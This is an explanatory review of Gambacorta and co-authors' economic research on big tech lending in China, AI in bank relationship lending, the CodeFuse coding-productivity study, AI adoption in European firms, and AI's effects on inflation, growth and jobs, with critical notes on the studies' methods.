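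Another reason for caution is that the lender, Ant Group, employed two of the five authors. It has also supplied data for Gambacorta's later research on programmers. The authors state that Ant had no influence on the paper's content, and there is no sign that it did. The records stayed at Ant's headquarters, where the authors ran their calculations, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. Lenders with disappointing results also have little reason to give researchers access to their data. A similar study, *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), uses 1.8 million loans from a leading Chinese online bank, but three of its authors also worked on *Data vs collateral*, so it provides little independent confirmation.

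Beck also asked whether the findings apply outside China. Alipay handled more than half of mobile and online payments there, and Alibaba's marketplaces had a similar share of online shopping. In a country where sellers use several platforms, each platform would have a less complete record of their sales, and the threat of exclusion would be weaker.

The result implies that when a rate rise lowers house prices, it affects big tech credit less than bank credit. This difference had little effect on the national economy, because at the end of 2017 financial technology credit of all kinds made up about 3% of the credit that Chinese firms, households and other non-bank borrowers owed. If all other credit fell by 6% and financial technology credit didn't fall at all, total credit would fall by 5.8%. The difference could still be important for small firms.

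Interest rates can also affect big tech lending through borrowers' expected profits. In the theoretical model in *Big tech financial intermediation and the macroeconomy*, a firm that defaults on a bank loan loses part of its property, while one that defaults on big tech credit loses access to the platform and some of its future profits. If a higher policy rate reduces those expected profits, the firm has less to lose by defaulting, so the platform cannot safely lend it as much. Beck adds that monetary policy may become more powerful if technology brings more firms into the financial system, because more firms would then have loans that respond to interest rates.

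### AI and close ties between banks and firms

Banks can use the same techniques, but they may benefit less from them when lending to customers they already know well. In the credit-scoring study, the machine-learning score had a smaller advantage among borrowers with a long banking history. This also suggests that AI might make long relationships less important, since a bank could learn from data what it used to take years to learn.

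*Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025) examines banks' use of AI in credit scoring and their lending relationships with firms in Italy. According to Gianmarco Ruzzier (2025), who discussed the paper at a Bank of Spain conference, a survey of banks recorded which ones used AI in credit scoring, and the credit register showed how long each firm had borrowed from each bank. Loan volumes and interest rates came from quarterly records for 2019 and 2020, so the study covers the year before the Covid-19 crisis and most of the crisis's first year.

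In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta and colleagues found that banks' investment in AI weakened the insurance that relationship lending gives firms in a crisis, and that this also affected firms' investment and employment. According to PwC Plus' summary of the paper, in normal times AI reduced the extra amount that banks charged customers who depended on them.

Customers therefore gain in ordinary years and lose some protection in a crisis. If AI halved both the extra interest and the saving in a crisis, the same firms would still choose a relationship bank but would gain half as much from doing so. If AI reduced the saving more than it reduced the extra interest, the firms most likely to run out of cash would suffer most.

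The Italian study avoids some problems of the Chinese ones, because its loan data don't come from a single lender with an interest in the outcome. Its weakness is that it covers the 2020 crisis, when the Italian government guaranteed many loans to firms. Banks therefore had less reason to rely on their own knowledge of a borrower, whether or not they used AI. Banks that invested in AI may also have cared less about close relationships with borrowers to begin with. A crisis without large public guarantees would show more clearly how much protection firms have lost.

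### Privacy and market power

A platform's advantages as a lender come from the same source as its market power. Gambacorta and colleagues describe a loop in which users generate data, the company uses the data to improve its services, and better services attract more users. The threat of exclusion from the platform discourages a seller from defaulting only if the seller has nowhere else to go. A big tech company can therefore be good at getting its loans repaid partly because its customers depend on it.

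In *Big techs in finance*, Gambacorta and his co-authors, including Doerr and Frost, argue that big techs make finance more efficient and bring in more customers, but can quickly dominate a market, discriminate between customers and damage privacy. A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. For example, making a platform share its data would help rival lenders compete but would also spread personal information more widely.

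Dosis and Lashkar (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Open Banking*, built a model in which a financial technology firm that relies on data competes with a bank that relies on collateral. They found that borrowers don't necessarily benefit when the firm has free access to their information. The case for sharing data therefore depends on how lenders would use it, such as to offer lower rates or to find out how much each customer is prepared to pay.

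China has tightened its rules since the period Gambacorta's data cover. In November 2020 the authorities stopped Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. In February 2021 the banking regulator ruled that a platform making loans jointly with a bank must supply at least 30% of the money, which gives the platform a stronger reason to avoid bad loans. A law on personal information took effect in November 2021, and in 2023 regulators fined Ant about RMB 7.1 billion. Since October 2025 banks have also had to publish the names of the platforms that help them find borrowers. The estimates in *Data vs collateral* therefore describe lending under looser rules, and MYbank's behaviour may have changed since.

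Gambacorta has also applied the argument about market power to AI companies. In *The AI supply chain* (2025), he and Vatsala Shreeti divide the industry into five layers: chips and other hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and the applications people use. High fixed costs favour large companies in several of these layers, and some big techs operate in more than one. A company that rents out computing power, for example, may also develop its own model and build it into software that millions of people already use. Gambacorta and Shreeti warn that this could leave customers with less choice and make it harder for new companies to compete. If many banks depend on the same few suppliers, a failure at one could also disrupt them all at once.

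## Generative AI, productivity and inflation: studies from 2024 to 2026

In September 2023 Ant Group, the lender in *Data vs collateral*, gave some of its programmers CodeFuse, its large language model for suggesting code, weeks before the rest. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used this delay to estimate how much more code people write with such a tool.

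### The CodeFuse study

The 335 programmers who had early access to CodeFuse worked in two departments and received instructions on using it. Another 884, in other departments, did not know it existed. The data covered the lines of code each programmer wrote in each of seven two-week periods, three of them before the launch.

A direct comparison would be misleading if one group contained better programmers, so the researchers first matched programmers across the two groups. They used each programmer's earlier output, job level and years of experience to estimate the probability of being in the group with CodeFuse. They then paired each CodeFuse user with one or more non-users whose estimated probability was within 0.01 percentage points of the user's.

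Next they compared how much each group's output had changed, a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

The subtraction removes any fixed gap between the groups and any event that affects both equally. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without CodeFuse.

The table shows average output before matching. Its figures for lines of code are converted back from the paper's averages, which are in natural logarithms.

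| Group | Before | After | Change in log | Lines per two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CodeFuse | 6.46 | 6.79 | +0.33 | about 640 to 890 |
| Without CodeFuse | 6.44 | 6.24 | −0.20 | about 630 to 510 |

The working paper's text swaps these figures between the two groups, so output appears to rise among the programmers without CodeFuse and fall among those with it. The summary table lists them correctly, and only that version fits the paper's conclusion.

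The two changes differ by 0.53. The paper reports a gain of 55% after matching, and 67% for programmers with no more than a year's experience. It treats a difference in logs as a percentage, which works only for small changes. If 0.55 is the difference in logs, as the graph labels indicate, the increase is e^0.55 − 1, or about 73%. For the less experienced programmers it would be about 95%.

Code taken directly from CodeFuse accounts for only 11 to 18 of the 55 points. The authors think the rest came from programmers using the time they saved to write other code. Some of it may instead be AI code that programmers rewrote heavily, because the authors counted a suggestion as accepted only if the programmer changed less than half of it.

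### What the 55% measures

Ant chose which departments received CodeFuse rather than assigning it at random. If those two departments also started a big project that autumn, the extra code would look like an effect of the tool. Matching can't solve this, because it makes individuals comparable but not their departments' workloads. The authors also describe the treatment group as employees who used CodeFuse. If they left out people who had access but ignored it, the group would contain the keener programmers. The working paper's subtitle calls the study a field experiment, while the 2026 journal version uses the more accurate term "quasi experiment".

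The authors attribute the fall in output among the other programmers to a week-long public holiday in October. A lost week would halve one of the four two-week totals after the launch and lower the average of their logs by about 0.17, which could account for most of the fall of 0.20. But the CodeFuse users had the same holiday and their output rose. If both groups took the same time off, subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of the holiday. If the two departments using CodeFuse were busy and took less time off, part of the apparent gain comes from their working more days.

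Logarithms also give a great deal of weight to people who write very little, since going from 10 lines to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. After the launch, the standard deviation of output fell from 2.61 to 2.15 among CodeFuse users and hardly changed among the others. So the gain may have come largely from people who had previously written almost nothing, in which case the total amount of code rose by less than the average suggests.

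More code doesn't necessarily mean better software, either. A good programmer may spend a morning replacing 300 lines with 50. The study doesn't measure errors, the time colleagues spent checking the new code, or the value of the finished software to Ant. These are serious omissions when a tool can produce text with little effort.

Randomised trials give a smaller figure. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an AI coding assistant. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. These trials are a safer guide to what such assistants did for programmers, because completed tasks are a better measure than lines of code and random assignment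 removes the problem of busy departments. However, they can't show whether the tasks were done equally well.

Both CodeFuse and the assistant in those trials suggested code for a person to accept or reject. AI agents now write, run and correct whole programs, while the programmer sets the task and reviews the result. An estimate from 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how much programmers gain from using agents.

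### Who benefited from CodeFuse

Gambacorta and colleagues found a positive but not statistically significant effect among senior programmers, whom they defined as those with more than a year's experience. The CodeFuse group included only about 134 of them, so the study could have missed a moderate gain.

The label "senior" may be misleading too. Nearly a quarter of the programmers held the highest of four job levels, yet average experience was only 1.65 years. The authors probably counted years at Ant rather than years in the profession. If so, some of their "juniors" were experienced programmers who had recently changed jobs and perhaps needed help with unfamiliar code.

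The authors attribute the difference to how often people used the tool. Programmers with less than two years' experience made about 900 requests each over eight weeks, and those with more than five years made about 450. They write that seniors asked for AI code about 70% less often than juniors, but the coefficient in their table, −0.643 in logs, implies about 47% less.

When seniors did use CodeFuse, they accepted nearly the same share of its suggestions as juniors. Acceptance rates were between 15% and 20% at every level of experience, and only two or three percentage points lower for complex tasks than for simple ones. The authors conclude that seniors gained less because they used CodeFuse less, and that the tool would have been just as useful to them. This doesn't follow, because seniors may have asked for suggestions only when they expected good ones. Their acceptance rate on those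 requests can't show how CodeFuse would have done on the work they did without it.

Cui and colleagues also found that less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it. Other research has found gains only among experienced programmers. Both findings could be right, since beginners have more to learn from suggestions but experienced programmers are better at recognising bad ones. Which group gains more probably depends on the tool and on whether researchers count lines of code, tasks or finished software.

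### AI use in European firms

A large productivity gain in coding may produce only a modest gain for a whole business, because most people are not programmers and programmers do more than write code. If coding takes up a tenth of a firm's working hours and its staff learn to do it 1.73 times as fast, the firm saves only about 4% of its hours.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which Gambacorta wrote with Aldasoro and four economists at the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, uses a survey of more than 12,000 non-financial firms, matched with their accounts. The authors estimate that using AI raises labour productivity, or output per worker, by 4%. This is a one-off increase, not an extra 4% every year.

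They could not simply compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, because well-run firms are more productive anyway and also more likely to try new technology. They needed an instrument, something that affects whether a firm uses AI but has no other connection with its productivity. For each EU firm, they found American firms in the same sector and of similar size that also resembled it in investment, innovation, financing and management. The share of those American firms that used AI served as the instrument. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

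1. AI use = a + b × AI use among similar US firms + controls
2. productivity = c + d × AI use predicted in step 1 + controls

The estimate of interest is *d*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of firms in one group of EU firms use AI because their American counterparts are keen on it, while only 30% do in a second group. If the first group is 0.4% more productive, and AI is the only reason, then the extra ten percentage points of AI use raised productivity by 0.4%. Going from no use to full use would raise it by ten times as much, or 4%.

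The result depends on AI being the only reason that adoption by American firms would predict productivity at the European firms matched to them. In a CEPR column, quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, Gambacorta and his co-authors argue that American adoption is "plausibly independent of EU-specific factors". This is reasonable, since a new German subsidy, for example, won't change what firms do in Ohio. But many influences on productivity are common to Europe and the United States. Better cloud software or stronger world demand for a product could lead American firms to adopt AI and also make similar European firms more productive, even if the European firms never used AI. Controls for sector and year remove some of these effects, but not those of a change that benefits only the better-managed firms within a sector.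 Such a change could affect the result because the study matched firms partly on management and investment. It also had only about 800 American firms to match with some 12,000 European ones.

According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the survey question covered firms' use of big data analytics and AI. This would include much older software, so the 4% does not measure generative AI alone.

Employment did not fall at firms that adopted AI, and wages there were higher. The researchers attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment and software. They stressed that the results might be a snapshot, according to heise online's *Economically significant*. Firms often buy a technology before they reorganise work around it, and job losses could come later.

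AI was used by 45% of firms with more than 250 employees but only 24% of those with 10 to 49, and the productivity gains went mainly to medium and large firms. An extra percentage point of spending on training strengthened AI's effect by 5.9%, according to Slashdot, compared with 2.4% for software and data. Taken literally, these are small amounts, since strengthening a 4% gain by 5.9% makes it about 4.2%. Firms that spend more on training may also have better managers, so it isn't clear that subsidizing training would have the same effect.

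Estimates for whole economies vary much more. In his Hong Kong slides, Gambacorta listed forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth in the United States: less than 0.1 percentage points (Daron Acemoglu), 0.4 to 0.9 (the OECD) and about 2.5 (Martin Baily and colleagues). Over ten years, the lowest figure would add less than 1% to output per worker and the highest about 28%.

### Output and inflation

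For a central bank, the timing of the productivity gain may matter as much as its size. If AI lets firms produce more, that should put downward pressure on prices, but people who expect to become richer may start spending more before the extra goods exist, pushing prices up.

Gambacorta, Aldasoro, Doerr and Daniel Rees, a co-author of the CodeFuse study, modelled these effects in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024). They used an index of each industry's exposure to AI to set how much its productivity would rise, and assumed that the rise was permanent. In the model, output, consumption and investment increase both immediately and in the long run, but the effect on inflation depends on whether households and firms anticipate the gains.

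Suppose that AI raises the amount an economy can produce by 1% this year and by 5% eventually. If households don't foresee the later gains, they base their spending on this year's income and might spend only 0.5% more. Firms then have more to sell than people want to buy, so they hold prices down. If households do foresee the gains, they know that their future incomes will be much higher and might borrow or save less in order to spend 2% more now. Firms may also invest early to be ready for the demand. Spending then grows faster than production, and prices rise. (These numbers are invented, but the directions are those in Gambacorta's slides.)

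A central bank would have reason to lower its policy rate in the first case and raise it in the second, even though the technology is the same. It can't use the model to determine which case applies, because the model takes expectations as an assumption. The size of the effects is also uncertain. The model builds on studies that found large gains for individual workers, and the European results suggest that gains for whole firms may be far smaller. The direction of the effect on inflation is more robust, since it depends mainly on whether spending or production moves first.

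*AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) describes a surge of AI investment, increasingly financed by debt, that has also boosted trade and share prices. It describes the effect on productivity as still uncertain and uneven. This looks more like the second case, because companies and shareholders are acting on expected gains that have mostly not arrived. Households without shares may not expect to become richer, though, so total spending could rise by less than the investment figures suggest.

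The same bulletin warns that AI makes the state of the economy harder to judge. Central banks usually treat fast growth as a sign that demand is outpacing supply and that inflation will follow. If AI is also raising supply, fast growth may not cause inflation, and raising rates would hold back an economy with room to grow. But if the productivity gains are smaller than expected, waiting to raise rates could let inflation take hold.

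The views in these studies are their authors' own. The BIS set out its position in a chapter of its 2024 annual economic report, arguing that AI would affect central banks' core work through the financial system and through productivity, consumption, investment and labour markets.

### Advanced and emerging economies

Since moving to the Emerging Markets unit, Gambacorta has also studied which countries are likely to gain from AI. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), he, Enisse Kharroubi, Aaron Mehrotra and Oliviero used data on 16 industries in 56 economies. Their method follows a 1998 paper by Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, which also inspired the instrument in the European study. The method compares industries within the same country, so a national recession that affects all of them doesn't distort the result. If AI matters, industries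 that depend on knowledge and mental work should do better relative to the others, especially in countries well prepared to use it.

The authors conclude that generative AI will probably benefit advanced economies more in the near term and widen the income gap between countries. These economies have more of the industries that can use it, such as finance, and better digital infrastructure and skills. It is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of being well prepared for it, because good universities and fast internet connections help a country's knowledge industries whether or not they use AI.

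*Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) argues that emerging economies with weak infrastructure, skills or institutions could gain more from AI by improving them. Emerging economies differ greatly, and this argument is more useful to a government than the average result because a government can invest in training and networks much sooner than it can build a large financial industry. In Hong Kong, Gambacorta compared the gains from AI to a growing pie from which countries receive slices of different sizes. He also noted that a few large companies dominate the AI supply chain, which would leave most countries buying the technology from abroad.

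### Two scenarios for jobs

His slides also set out two scenarios for the labour market from a 2024 policy brief he wrote with Aldasoro, Doerr, Gelos and Rees. In the optimistic one, AI raises productivity, few people lose their jobs and the financial system faces little danger. The disruptive one involves artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In this scenario, many people lose their jobs, income and wealth shift on a large scale, and loan defaults threaten financial stability. Between the two, Gambacorta wrote "Land in the middle?" but gave no probabilities.

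Almost all the evidence Gambacorta presented in Hong Kong concerns the optimistic scenario, because it came from people who kept their jobs and used AI to work faster. The European study, published nine months later, found no job losses, which fits that scenario but would also fit the early years of the other one. Firms have little reason to dismiss staff until AI can do most of their work, so gradual improvements in AI could have little effect on employment for years and then a large one.

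In the disruptive scenario, output could rise quickly while much of the income went to the owners of AI systems. People who lost their wages would still owe their mortgages, and some might be unable to repay them. Gambacorta had dealt with AI's effects on finance in *Intelligent financial system*, another joint paper from 2024. The link between lost jobs and unpaid loans is also related to his early work on bank capital and lending.
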